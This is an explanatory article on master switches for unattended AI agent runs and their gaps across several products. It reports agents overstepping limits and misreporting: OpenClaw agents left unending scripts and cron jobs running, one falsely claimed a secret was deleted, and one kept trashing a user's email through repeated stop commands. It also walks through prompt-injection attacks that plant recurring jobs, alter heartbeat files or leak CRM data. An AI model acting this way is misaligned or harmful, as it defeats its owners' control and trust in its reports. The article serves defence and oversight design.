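# Master switches for autonomous, scheduled and background execution in AI agent products

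## What unattended execution is and where it can be switched off

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, such as a shell (a command line for running programs), a web browser, an email account or a database. Software around the model executes each call and returns the result, and the model then chooses the next call. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article on halting AI systems, distinguishes agents from chatbots by this access to tools. An agent can correct a customer's record, for example, whereas a chatbot can only explain how to do it.

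Agents differ in how much they do without a person. *The Law of Stop* describes a range of autonomy. At the low end, the system only proposes an action and a person approves it. Further along, it handles well-defined subtasks alone and hands control back when it meets something unexpected. At the high end, it runs continuously, and a person can at most override it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents. To be included, a product had to be able to make at least three tool calls on its own, write to a computer as well as read from it, and work from loosely specified instructions with little oversight. The features the index checked for each product included emergency stops.

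An unattended run is an agent run with no person watching or available to respond. A master switch is a single control that turns a whole class of these runs on or off for a device, a workspace (a team's shared account in a product) or an organisation, regardless of the permissions that individual tasks and tools have. Its effect depends on which part of the system behind a run it acts on.

### A nightly run from start to finish

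Suppose a sales manager wants an agent to update the customer database from the team's email every night. She writes a prompt once, telling the agent to read the messages that arrived since yesterday, find customers who report a new address or contact person, correct their records, and post a list of the changes to the team's Slack channel. The product stores this prompt with the settings each run needs. In the cloud version of scheduled tasks for Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, those settings include connectors, which let the agent read from and write to outside services. A new task gets all of the user's connectors unless she removes some. If the sales manager once linked her calendar and file storage, the nightly task can write to those too.

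Next, a trigger starts a run. Here the trigger is a time, usually written in the notation of cron, a Unix program for timed jobs, where `0 2 * * *` means 2 a.m. every day. Claude Code's cloud tasks can also start when another program calls them or when an event occurs in a GitHub repository, and one task can have several triggers. Deleting the 2 a.m. schedule therefore leaves any other triggers active.

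The scheduler is the program that stores tasks and starts them when they are due. If it runs on the vendor's servers, the task runs even when the sales manager's laptop is closed. The scheduler may also run on her own machine. Anthropic's desktop app, for example, checks for due tasks every minute, but only while the app is open and the computer is awake.

At the set time, the scheduler opens a new session, a conversation that begins with the stored prompt. Anthropic has the model treat that prompt as its assignment but not as live input from the user, so the prompt cannot count as consent to anything that comes up during the run. If the agent finds forty duplicate records and needs permission to delete them, the prompt the sales manager wrote last month does not give it that permission.

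An unattended run needs credentials to reach the mailbox and the database, so it uses somebody's. In the sales team's case, the database log will show the manager editing records at 2:10 a.m. Whatever a Claude Code task does through a connector appears under the user's own name. According to Snowflake's *CoCo automations in CLI and Snowsight (Preview)*, Snowflake's agent also runs a saved prompt as the user who created it. OpenAI's workspace agents, which teams share inside ChatGPT, work differently in Slack because Slack cannot pause a run while each person signs in. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), agents running in Slack generally use a shared connection or one that their builder set up.

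Then the agent uses tool calls to list the new messages, open one, look up the sender, write the new address and open the next. At the end it posts its list to Slack, and the product saves a record of the run. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, puts findings in an inbox and automatically archives the run if there is nothing to report, according to OpenAI's *Automations*.

### Scheduled, event-driven and continuing work

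The nightly task is scheduled work because a clock starts it. If each incoming message started it instead, it would be event-driven. Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, a guide for people who build agents in its Copilot Studio, gives a nearly identical example, an agent that copies information from incoming emails into new rows of a Dataverse database. The event produces a payload, a message that combines data about the event with instructions, and the agent chooses among the actions its author defined. Microsoft's *Add an event trigger* warns that a published agent reacts automatically every time the event occurs. Unlike a timer, an email trigger lets anyone who can write to the inbox start a run, so outsiders set the pace and supply some of the text.

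Background work is harder to recognise as unattended when it continues from a session that a person started. In Claude Code, the `/loop` command repeats a prompt at intervals while the session stays open. If the user doesn't specify an interval, the model picks a delay of between one minute and one hour after each round. Closing the terminal window ends the loop, but Anthropic states that the loop keeps running without a terminal if the user moves the session to the background. Anthropic also says that sessions started from Claude Code's overview screen keep running after the user closes that screen. Codex has "thread automations", which resume an existing conversation on a schedule and keep its context.

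*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes two kinds of timed work in OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. A "heartbeat" wakes the agent in the main conversation, every 30 minutes by default, to read a checklist. Cron jobs can run in separate sessions with no access to that conversation's history.

Unattended work that inherits a session's context also inherits the approvals given in it. When a Claude Code loop runs on its built-in maintenance prompt, it may push code or delete things if that continues something the transcript already authorised, so approval given in the afternoon can cover an action at midnight. A cloud task's stored prompt carries no such approval. A rule that assumes all unattended work consists of "scheduled tasks" will miss these inherited approvals.

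### Where a control can act

The earliest point at which unattended execution can be switched off is when a task is created. Microsoft's *Data policy example* shows how an administrator can stop people from adding event triggers to their agents, and anyone who tries gets an error and a suggestion to contact an administrator. A block that acts only at this point stops new tasks from being added, but existing tasks still run. It can also miss tasks created by agents. *Springdrift* (2026) describes a system for long-running agents in which the agent creates and changes scheduled jobs, including its own work sessions and follow-ups. The block has to apply to the agent's scheduling tools as well as to the form people use.

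A control at the start of a run works inside the scheduler, which checks a setting before it starts any stored task, old or new. Claude Code has an environment variable (a setting that programs read from the system they run on) that disables the scheduler inside its sessions, and tasks already on the list then stop firing, according to Anthropic. This type of control does not stop a run that has already begun. Anthropic also lets developers put agents on a timer through its programming interface, and according to its *Scheduled deployments*, a pause suppresses later triggers but lets sessions already running continue. This convention is older than agents. In Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on groups of machines, suspending the schedule for a timed job has no effect on jobs that have started, according to Kubernetes' *CronJob*. If the sales manager pauses her task at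 five past two because the agent is writing nonsense into the database, the agent can therefore keep writing. *AgentStripes* (2026), a checklist for judging how mature an agent is, requires an emergency stop to end ongoing work, so this type of control would not qualify.

The most familiar controls apply to each step of a run. A tool permission allows, denies or requires approval for a particular action. A sandbox enforces limits on the files, network and programs an agent can reach. In Codex, a read-only sandbox makes a tool call fail if it needs to change a file or use the network; with full access, the agent can do both without asking. Claude Code's cloud runs normally start in a mode where a second model allows or blocks actions that would otherwise wait for a person. Such controls can stop a bad write in the middle of a run, which a scheduler setting cannot, but they don't end the run.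 An agent blocked from writing to the customer database can still read the whole inbox, use up paid capacity, post to Slack and start again the next night.

Controls on steps also have gaps between them. In Anthropic's cloud tasks, an environment can restrict which internet hosts a run may contact, but connectors reach their services through Anthropic's own servers and don't need an entry on the list of allowed hosts. Tightening the network setting therefore doesn't stop the agent from reaching a mailbox through the mail connector. Removing the connector closes that route.

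Unattended execution can also be stopped by revoking the agent's credentials. If the mailbox no longer accepts the run's login, the agent cannot read the mail, regardless of its prompt. When Claude Code's cloud tasks lose their GitHub connection, they skip runs for up to 72 hours and resume automatically if the user reconnects in that time. After 72 hours, the task turns off until the user turns it back on. According to Microsoft, a Copilot Studio agent that lacks the login for an action asks the user for it and cannot continue the session without an answer. Revoking one credential does not block anything the agent can reach with others. It also interrupts the sales manager's own daytime work with the agent, which depends on the same connection to her mailbox.

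Last, someone can end the process or turn off the machine, which does stop a run in progress. Kubernetes again offers a clear example, because it has a second suspend setting, on the job itself instead of on its schedule. According to *KEP-2232*, the Kubernetes design document for that setting, suspending an active job sends its running processes a termination signal and removes them after a grace period. For the inbox task, that would stop the agent from changing more records but would not undo the changes it had already made. The shutdown also has to happen on the machine where the agent is running, since shutting the laptop does not stop a run in the vendor's cloud.

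Ending the agent also does not stop everything it set up. *AgentLoupe* (2026), a paper on tracing agents' actions through the operating system, describes an agent that writes a script and adds a line to the machine's cron table to run it every hour. The script keeps running after the agent exits because the operating system's scheduler starts it, so a switch in the agent product cannot stop it.

### How a master switch differs from its neighbours

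Pausing one task is the control people most easily mistake for a master switch. Most products with scheduled tasks have an on/off setting for each task. Microsoft's *Automation* page for its cloud-operations agent also has a single list on which a user can select several automations and act on them together. But even if she pauses every automation on the list, a task that a colleague creates a minute later starts as usual. Anthropic's toggle for organisations applies to cloud tasks as a class. When an owner turns it off, existing cloud tasks stop running and members cannot create new ones.

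A tool permission controls what an agent may do, such as whether it can delete customer records, and usually applies whether or not anybody is watching. With a master switch, an organisation can let staff use an agent with broad permissions while they are present but forbid the same agent to start by itself. A sandbox limits the damage a run can do but doesn't affect whether the run takes place. Volume caps are closer to a master switch, though they only slow unattended work and don't turn it off. *Springdrift* by default allows 20 autonomous cycles and 500,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) per hour, and skips jobs for the rest of the hour once either limit is reached.

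### What can go wrong with nobody there

When nobody is there to answer an approval prompt, an unattended run either stalls, as Anthropic's desktop tasks do, or proceeds under a setting that doesn't require approval. A scheduled prompt can keep running months after its instructions are out of date. Even one late start can make a prompt wrong, since a laptop that was asleep all day may run a 9 a.m. task at 11 p.m. Content the agent reads, such as a customer's email, can contain injected instructions, which are hidden commands that the agent follows as if its user had given them. An agent that runs on one person's credentials can also give other people access to data they shouldn't have, and Microsoft warns that users of a published agent may get at data through its author's account.

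Unattended runs accumulate costs without anyone deciding to spend the money. Developers can set a budget on one of Anthropic's scheduled deployments, but it applies to each run separately, so a $20 cap on a nightly run permits about $600 over thirty nights. As of April 2026, OpenAI offered no budget cap for an individual workspace agent.

Users notice problems late, partly because the record of a run can make it look more successful than it was. In Claude Code's history, "Succeeded" means that the session ended without a reported failure. Blocked requests and unfinished work appear only in the transcript, so the sales manager who just skims the statuses may learn of the wrong addresses from her customers.

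### Five questions for any switch

Two controls with the same label can behave quite differently. Five questions bring the differences out.

1. What does the switch cover? The scope may be a task, an agent, a user, a device, a repository, a workspace or an organisation. It also matters which kinds of unattended work fall inside it. The environment variable in Claude Code, for instance, belongs to the scheduler inside a session, while cloud tasks have a scheduler of their own.

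2. What happens to runs in progress? They may finish, stop after the current step, or end in the middle of one. For the inbox task an abrupt end could leave a customer with a new street and an old postcode.

3. Who may override it? An administrator's managed setting is one that users cannot change. Weaker switches leave a way round: while one of Anthropic's scheduled deployments is paused, a developer can still start it by hand.

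4. What is the default? In Kubernetes the suspend field starts out false, which means that schedules run until somebody intervenes. A related matter is what happens when the program cannot read or confirm the policy. A system that refuses to run in that state fails closed.

5. What happens on switching back on? Anthropic's scheduled deployments resume at the next scheduled time and drop whatever they missed. Kubernetes does the opposite for a schedule without a starting deadline: missed jobs start immediately. An administrator who pauses the inbox task because of a suspicious email would, on the Kubernetes pattern, set it to work on the same inbox the moment she lifts the pause.

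## Injected instructions and forgotten jobs in unattended agents

The evidence on what goes wrong in unattended runs comes from one live trial and a larger body of security research. The trial is more useful for understanding accidents. The security research covers deliberate attacks by outsiders, mostly in demonstrations, so it shows that an attack can work but gives little indication of how common such attacks are.

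### Endless processes in a live trial

For the paper *Agents of Chaos*, researchers at Northeastern University and elsewhere ran six OpenClaw agents around the clock on isolated virtual machines. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an email account, Discord access, unrestricted shell access and an owner who set it up and administered it. Over two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to break the agents, often by posing as outsiders with no authority over them. The team wrote up eleven cases to show that particular failures can happen, but did not estimate how often they do.

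In one case, two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and took one of them, Flux, offline. In fact, a user had been prompting them every few messages. To find out whether a real loop was possible, the team had someone who owned neither agent try four times to start one through Discord.

The outsider first asked an agent called Ash to keep checking its files until nothing changed, but this attempt failed because Ash stopped after about three minutes. The outsider then asked Ash to write the time of each check into a file and also watch that file for changes. Ash started two shell scripts, one to update the file and one to monitor it, with no condition for ending either, and reported that the setup was complete. When the outsider asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash listed wasted resources and processes that are hard to kill, but it left both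 scripts running and offered to build a larger version.

The third attempt put Ash in touch with Flux. Flux treated its own earlier messages as coming from a second copy of itself, posted its source code publicly to compare, and ended the exchange after about six minutes. In the fourth, the outsider told both agents to answer each other's posts with a thought and a follow-up question. That exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. During it, Flux set up a cron job with no end date to check for new messages from Ash.

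Spread over nine days, 60,000 tokens is fewer than 300 an hour, so the loop would never have reached the hourly cap of 500,000 tokens in *Springdrift*. A loop like this can last partly because it uses few tokens at any one time.

A master switch that covered only OpenClaw's scheduler would have done little here. In the nine-day exchange, each agent's message started the other's next turn, without a timer. A switch that also covered incoming messages would have ended the exchange as soon as somebody used it. Flux's polling job would have stopped if it was in OpenClaw's scheduler, but not if Flux had added it to the machine's cron table. The two shell scripts were ordinary processes on the virtual machine, so neither switch would have stopped them, but shutting down the machine would have.

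Telling an agent to stop is not a substitute for a switch. An agent called Ash announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but it still replied whenever someone new addressed it because it had no way to mute incoming messages. An agent's report is also not good evidence that something has ended. After wiping its own email setup, Ash claimed to have deleted a secret, but its owner could still see the message in the mailbox on the provider's website.

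The trial is weaker evidence about scheduled runs. Heartbeats and cron jobs were buggy, and scheduled tasks often failed to fire. The team's upgrade of OpenClaw on 10 February fixed part of the problem. People started most of the agents' actions and often had to restart jobs by hand. The leftover scripts therefore came from requests a person made in conversation, and became unattended only when that person moved on.

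### What a schedule adds to an injection

A prompt injection normally affects only the session in which the agent reads it. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) points out that without some form of persistence, an attacker has to inject the instructions again for each interaction. With a scheduled job, once the instructions are in the stored prompt or in a file that the job reads, every later run receives them. The attacker needs no further access to the inbox or document that carried them.

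Each later run also has the owner's credentials. If an email containing injected instructions added a second task beside the sales manager's nightly one, that task could change the same customer records in her name, and deleting the email would not remove the task.

Malicious instructions saved in an assistant's memory usually can't run until the user comes back. In Radware's *ZombieAgent*, a shared file caused ChatGPT to save such instructions, and ChatGPT then leaked data before answering each of the user's questions. OpenClaw's heartbeat starts the agent every half hour, so injected instructions can run up to 48 times a day while the user is away.

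An injection can also get in during a scheduled run, as when the scheduler prompts the personal agents in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) to check the inbox for urgent mail.

Storing a prompt can also hide where it came from. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed that coding agents can receive a scheduled prompt as a user message even if its text came from an untrusted file. The paper's attacks through scheduled tasks achieved all 13 test goals in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, although in Claude Code these attacks were tested only without automatic review of actions.

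Attacks succeed less often in a single session. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents, includes 30 standard cases in which an attacker uses an email, file or web page to try to take over the agent within one session. These attacks succeeded in seven cases against Codex (23.3%) and five against Claude Code (16.7%). In the benchmark's tests on OpenClaw's long-term memory file, the agent later carried out the attacker's action in 43.3% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 93.3% with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The gap suggests that agents tend to follow instructions once these are among their own files, but the tests used different products and models, so it does not measure the effect of persistence alone.

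### Injections that created or altered recurring work

OpenClaw reserves its scheduling tool for the agent's owner, so a stranger cannot schedule a job just by emailing the agent. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) describes a way around this. An attacker sends an email recommending a harmless-sounding daily check, and the agent saves a summary of the email that includes an address the attacker controls. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the check from the email. The agent creates a job that sends its results to the attacker's address, and OpenClaw accepts the job as the owner's request.

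Maloyan and Namiot tested the last step by giving an unnamed model the saved note, the owner's request and OpenClaw's standard warning about untrusted content. In 19 of 20 trials, the model produced a valid job containing the attacker's address. In a two-stage version, this happened in 7 of 10 trials. These trials were small and simulated, and the attack needs scheduling and outbound network access, which their baseline OpenClaw configuration does not include. The owner had asked for a health check but not for a copy of its results to go to a stranger, and the warning did not prevent that.

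Their proposed defence is a check outside the model that records where each piece of text came from and refuses to create a job containing untrusted material unless the owner approves that exact job. It blocked the attack in their mock version of OpenClaw. OpenClaw's maintainers had turned down a similar community proposal earlier.

In other demonstrations, the user never requested a job. *Agent Commander*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, presents a server from which hijacked agents regularly collect new instructions in plain language. In NanoClaw, a lighter alternative to OpenClaw, a malicious web page led the agent to add a recurring task that checked in with the server. In OpenClaw, text injected through an email altered the agent's heartbeat checklist without any human action. A heartbeat that finds nothing to report sends the user no message, and the attack could use this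 feature to avoid alerting the user.

The post gives no success rate, but its account suggests the method is unreliable. One OpenClaw agent found the added instructions while summarising its notes for the day. Another stopped following them after a while, and some carried them out only in part. The NanoClaw attack was unusually easy because the default installation fell back to an old Claude model. Claude Opus 4.6 caught more attempts, but the author still found reliable ways past it after some testing.

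HiddenLayer's *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* demonstrates the same weakness with a web page that changed the heartbeat file. MITRE (2026), a research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems, dates that demonstration to 3 February 2026. OpenClaw now marks web pages, emails and other outside content as untrusted. According to Terra Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability Research*, the agent would ignore instructions inside these markers, but the heartbeat file has no marker because it belongs to the agent's own workspace. An add-on that can write to the file could therefore still give the agent instructions. The markers may also protect less than Terra suggests, since Maloyan and Namiot's trials included them.

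The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* describes a related attack on ChatGPT, which the security company Zenity named AgentForger. The attack began with one click on a manipulated link, rather than with an agent reading hostile content. The click created a new agent that reused the victim's existing app permissions and skipped the approval steps for sensitive actions. The agent then collected new tasks from the attacker every five minutes.

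If a master switch for scheduled work had already been off, the NanoClaw task, the ChatGPT agent's five-minute schedule and the job in Maloyan and Namiot's scenario would not have started any runs. The switch would not have stopped the original session, in which a hijacked agent could already do damage. Turning it off later would shorten the attack, but a day's delay would allow 288 runs on a five-minute schedule. For the ChatGPT agent, which runs in OpenAI's cloud, the switch would have to apply to the user's account or workspace.

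If a switch stops OpenClaw's cron jobs but not its heartbeats, the agent still follows a heartbeat checklist that an attacker has altered. A switch that stops both leaves the attacker's text in place, so the attack resumes when someone re-enables them. The administrator has to inspect the stored tasks and the checklist before doing so.

The agent also must not be able to change the switch. In *Agents of Chaos*, the agents could edit every file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions. MITRE describes another OpenClaw attack in which an intruder could change the agent's configuration to turn off user confirmation. The intruder could presumably also turn a scheduler back on if its setting were in the same configuration. A managed setting avoids this if it is stored on a server that the agent cannot write to.

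### Agents that an incoming email starts

Some companies set up agents to start whenever an email arrives, so an attacker doesn't need to create a job. Zenity studied one that McKinsey had built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio to handle customer requests. Microsoft had presented it as a flagship example on its YouTube channel. For *AgentFlayer*, Zenity Labs built a simplified replica with a small file of account owners and a connection to the customer database Salesforce, and didn't attack McKinsey's own system.

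Cloud Security Alliance's *A Copilot Studio Story* describes an attack that used several emails to extract data from an agent, without any employee opening a message or clicking on anything. The agent processed every email sent to an inbox, whoever the sender was, so the attacker's first message could get it to reveal which tools it had. Later messages used that information. One got the agent to send back the whole file of account owners, about ten rows, within seconds. Another got it to return dozens of Salesforce customer records in a single reply.

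Zenity demonstrated these leaks but gave no success rate. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), an independent commentary, expresses a general suspicion that security researchers overhype their findings but calls this report sobering. The demonstration used a replica, which limits what it proves about McKinsey's data but doesn't weaken the point about the trigger, since McKinsey's agent also accepted email from anyone.

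An open inbox also lets an attacker try repeatedly. If each email independently had a 16.7% chance of success, *AutoRedClaw*'s rate for Claude Code, the chance of at least one success in ten emails would be 1 − (1 − 0.167)^10, or about 84%. Real attempts are not independent, and a customer service agent may do better or worse than a coding agent. But a low success rate per message gives little protection when a stranger can send any number of messages.

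Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, issued a fix on 24 April and paid a bounty of $8,000. Zenity confirmed that its original messages no longer worked. Its tests suggested that the fix was mainly a filter that recognises injected instructions, and it warned that other wordings could still get through.

A master switch for scheduled tasks would not have prevented the leak, because the agent did not run on a schedule. A switch that also turned off event triggers would have prevented it if used beforehand, but would also have stopped the agent from answering customers. Using it after the first leak would have protected only the records that the attacker had not yet requested, and each run took seconds. Such a switch is most useful when people know about a flaw and are waiting for a fix. Zenity published its report on 7 July, more than ten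 weeks after the fix, so few administrators would have known to use the switch in time. Zenity advises specifying which addresses can trigger the agent, which keeps strangers out and leaves the service running.

### Jobs outside the product's scheduler

The hardest cases for a master switch are jobs that an agent registers with the operating system. This can happen without an attacker, as with the hourly script in *AgentLoupe*, or an attacker can cause it, as in Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?*

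Zenity's demonstration assumes an employee who runs OpenClaw on a work computer and connects it to the company's Slack and Google accounts. The agent processes a document with hidden instructions, which cause it to add a chat connection that the attacker controls. The attacker can then give the agent orders as a legitimate user would. Zenity used this connection to make the agent create a Windows scheduled task that ran every two minutes. The task rewrote the file that defines the agent's identity and behaviour so that the agent would fetch further instructions from the attacker's server. OpenClaw loads this file in every interaction.

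Removing the chat connection or turning off OpenClaw's scheduler does not end this, because Windows runs the task. A switch that blocked every unattended OpenClaw run would keep the agent from acting on the altered file, but only until the employee next used the agent in person, when it would load the attacker's instructions again.

The researchers then used OpenClaw to install a conventional remote-control program on the computer. After that, the attacker no longer needed the agent, so a switch for agents would have made no difference. Zenity did not publish a success rate or the text of the injection. It says the attack used only functions OpenClaw is meant to have, so there was no single software flaw to patch.

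A master switch could have prevented the Windows task only by blocking the run that read the document. The switch would not have applied if the employee had asked for a summary while sitting at the computer, because that run would have been attended. Preventing the task in that case requires limiting the agent's tools, such as with a sandbox that cannot register jobs with the host machine.

*Agent Commander* recommends a kill switch for compromised agents, credentials that people can replace quickly, and monitoring for changes to configuration files. On a machine like Zenity's, the administrator also has to check the operating system's scheduled tasks and running processes. If she repairs the identity file before removing the Windows task, the task will overwrite her repair within two minutes.

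## OpenClaw's scheduler switch and the inbox deletion of February 2026

People install OpenClaw on computers they control, such as a Mac mini at home or a rented server. Its central program, the Gateway, runs continuously and connects the agent to messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Discord, so the owner can give it instructions from a phone. Early press reports may call it Clawdbot or Moltbot. It became OpenClaw on 30 January 2026, according to the software developer Willison (2026).

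The Gateway also contains the scheduler. According to OpenClaw's *How automations work*, the Gateway must be running for scheduled jobs to start. OpenClaw now calls these jobs automations, but the settings still use the older name, cron.

### What the scheduler switch stops

The `cron.enabled` setting, which is on by default, is the closest thing OpenClaw has to a master switch for scheduled work. According to OpenClaw, turning it off pauses all stored jobs but keeps their prompts and schedules in the database. OpenClaw's *Manage automations* lists the environment variable `OPENCLAW_SKIP_CRON=1` as another way to do the same.

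The switch covers more than timed jobs. OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* describes jobs that run once at a set time, repeat at a fixed interval or follow a cron expression. A job can also start when a particular command finishes, or when a program that the Gateway keeps running prints certain lines. Users can attach a short script to a job as a condition. The script runs each time the job is due, and the agent starts only if the script finds something to act on. For example, a script could check every 30 seconds whether a pull request's tests have changed from passing to failing, and start the agent only when they do.

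A narrower setting, `cron.triggers.enabled`, turns off some event-driven features: condition scripts, jobs that consist of a script instead of a prompt, and jobs that depend on a running program's output. Ordinary timed jobs keep running. OpenClaw also describes jobs that wait for a command to finish as event triggers, but does not list them among the things this setting disables. To be sure they are off, the owner has to disable them one by one or turn off the whole scheduler.

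Event triggers have been on by default since version 2026.8.1, according to OpenClaw's release notes, *v2026.8.1* (2026). Owners who had never changed the setting presumably got them with that upgrade. The sample configuration in OpenClaw's guide still has them off, so anyone who copies it gets the more cautious setting.

The definition of `cron.enabled` does not mention runs in progress. Since version 2026.8.1, however, disabling or removing a single job also stops its active run, so if one job is doing damage, it is safer to disable that job before turning off the scheduler. OpenClaw also automatically disables a recurring job after ten failures in a row. This helps with a job that keeps crashing, but not with one that writes wrong addresses into a customer database without errors, because those runs don't count as failures.

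`cron.enabled` is an ordinary configuration setting, so anyone who can edit the installation's configuration can turn the scheduler back on. OpenClaw protects individual jobs more carefully. An owner can ask the agent in chat to change or remove any job, but the Gateway first checks that the message came from a listed owner or a signed-in administrator. If it did, the Gateway grants a permission that covers one operation and expires after 60 seconds. A stranger's message in a group chat does not give the agent this permission. These checks apply to requests made through the scheduling tool, so they would not necessarily stop an agent with unrestricted shell access from editing the configuration file.

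### Work that continues with the scheduler off

With `cron.enabled` off, an OpenClaw agent can still start work in the middle of the night. Suppose its owner asks it in the evening to convert a large folder of videos and then goes to bed. The agent starts the conversion as a background command. When the command finishes at 3 a.m., OpenClaw gives the agent another turn in the same conversation to deal with the result, and the agent acts with whatever authority the conversation has at that point. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, such follow-ups do not need an enabled scheduler, and neither do follow-ups to tasks, restarts or hooks (which let outside programs call the agent).

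This design is defensible because a follow-up usually continues something the owner asked for, and blocking it would leave ordinary requests unfinished. The owner who turned off a noisy daily report would not expect the video conversion to stop as well.

The case is weaker for hooks, because an outsider can trigger them. OpenClaw can receive notices of new Gmail messages through a hook, and according to the 2026.8.1 release notes, event-driven wakes remain available when the scheduler is off, so an email could still start a run. Limits on the email trigger itself reduce this risk more than the scheduler switch does. OpenClaw's newer watcher for IMAP mailboxes (IMAP is a common standard for reading email) is off by default, accepts mail only from approved and authenticated senders, and starts an agent that cannot send or change messages.

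A person can also start a job by hand with the command `openclaw automations run`. By default, the command forces a run, which skips any condition attached to the job and overrides the job's own disabled setting. Programs that call the Gateway directly can instead use a mode that does not run disabled jobs.

Turning off OpenClaw's scheduler does not preserve evidence, because OpenClaw continues to delete old records while scheduled execution is disabled. It keeps the sessions of completed isolated runs (runs with their own conversation) for 24 hours by default and the run history for seven days. An owner who notices a suspicious job on Friday evening and turns off the scheduler may find on Monday that the session is gone. She also has to change the retention setting or copy the record before it is deleted.

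### From one heartbeat to ordinary jobs

When *Agents of Chaos* described OpenClaw, heartbeats and cron jobs were still separate mechanisms, so an owner who wanted no timed work presumably had to turn off both. The heartbeat's checklist was a file called `HEARTBEAT.md`.

Version 2026.8.1 put heartbeats under the scheduler, so disabling cron stops them too. OpenClaw also stopped reading `HEARTBEAT.md` while running. It has since replaced the remaining heartbeat settings with ordinary jobs, each with its own schedule, prompt and history. An upgrade tool called Doctor converts existing installations. It turns tasks in the old checklist into separate jobs and keeps disabled heartbeats disabled.

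For scheduled checks, this closes the gap that let an attacker's heartbeat instructions stay active when a switch turned off only cron jobs. It does not clean up an infected installation. Doctor imports the old checklist, so it could also import a line that an attacker added before the upgrade. During a run, the agent can also rewrite its job's private notes, which OpenClaw includes in later runs of that job. Injected instructions could persist there, although a job cannot change another job's notes this way.

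OpenClaw's setup creates one enabled job, called "Proactive check", which runs even if the owner never schedules anything. It normally runs every 30 minutes in the agent's main conversation, waits until the agent is idle, and sends anything worth reporting to the owner as a direct message. The job skips its run if its checklist exists but is empty, but still runs if the checklist is missing. If the owner deletes the job, later restarts do not recreate it.

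OpenClaw kept the old heartbeat control, `set-heartbeats`, for programs that still use it, but it now affects only the converted heartbeats and the default check. If the owner adds a second job that checks her inbox every half hour, `set-heartbeats` turns off only one of the two jobs, even though they do much the same thing. The control dates from when periodic checking was a separate function. Any job can now do it, and only `cron.enabled` covers all jobs.

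### Switching the scheduler back on

By default, OpenClaw catches up on scheduled jobs it missed, because `cron.skipMissedJobs` is off unless the owner changes it. OpenClaw describes this setting as covering jobs missed while the Gateway was offline. Suppose a sales manager runs a nightly inbox task on an office Mac mini, and the machine is off from Thursday to Monday. When the Gateway restarts on Monday morning, it finds the task overdue and schedules a catch-up run. The job record has one field for the next run time, so the task would probably run once rather than four times.

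When the Gateway starts, OpenClaw delays the catch-up run so that overdue agent jobs do not compete with its own startup, and it spaces the jobs out. The delay gives an owner a little time to cancel a job, but the missed work does not expire. It remains pending even if the Gateway restarts again before the catch-up run.

With `skipMissedJobs` on, recurring jobs skip missed runs and wait for their next scheduled time, as Anthropic's scheduled deployments do. One-time jobs catch up under either setting, so a one-time job to email all customers on Friday could still run on Monday. If a shutdown interrupts a one-time job, OpenClaw repeats it only if its records prove that delivery of the result had not begun. Otherwise, it leaves the job disabled and marks the outcome as unknown. This safeguard covers messages but not every other effect of a tool. If the job had changed half of the customer records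 before the interruption, a repeat could change them again.

OpenClaw's description doesn't say what happens to jobs that came due while the Gateway was on and only `cron.enabled` was off. The scheduler works from stored run times, so it may well treat those jobs as overdue too, and a careful owner would assume that it does. Before turning the scheduler back on, she can list all stored jobs, including disabled ones, and disable or delete any she doesn't trust. If she doesn't want any overdue jobs to run, she can turn on `skipMissedJobs` and check the one-time jobs separately.

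### The deletion of Summer Yue's email

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, posted on X that her OpenClaw agent was rapidly deleting her inbox and that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini. Willison reproduced her words and described her screenshots the same day, and PC Gamer (2026) quoted one of her later replies. Together, these two sources are closer to her own account than most of the coverage.

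Yue had asked the agent to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and had told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. She then connected the agent to her real inbox, which was far larger.

Her screenshots cover about three minutes. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands throughout. In a comment in one command, it described a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on its keep list. In another comment, it described looping until all the old mail was gone.

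The number of emails is uncertain. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reported more than 200 and attributed the report to Yue. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* and the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an incident database entry whose text is marked as AI-generated, both put the number in the hundreds. The posts that Willison and PC Gamer reproduced contain no number. Hundreds is plausible for a large inbox and a looping command, but the press figures may well have a common origin, so their agreement is weak evidence. The agent's comments mention trashing messages, which leaves open whether Yue could restore them.

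Yue attributed the lost instruction to compaction. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, including the whole conversation so far and the results of every tool call. When an agent searches a big inbox, the lists of messages soon take up most of that space. The software then replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, and the model can no longer see anything the summary leaves out. In Yue's case, a summary could have kept the task of clearing out old mail but dropped the condition that she had to agree first. A small test inbox would never have filled the space, which would explain why she had used the agent for weeks without encountering this problem.

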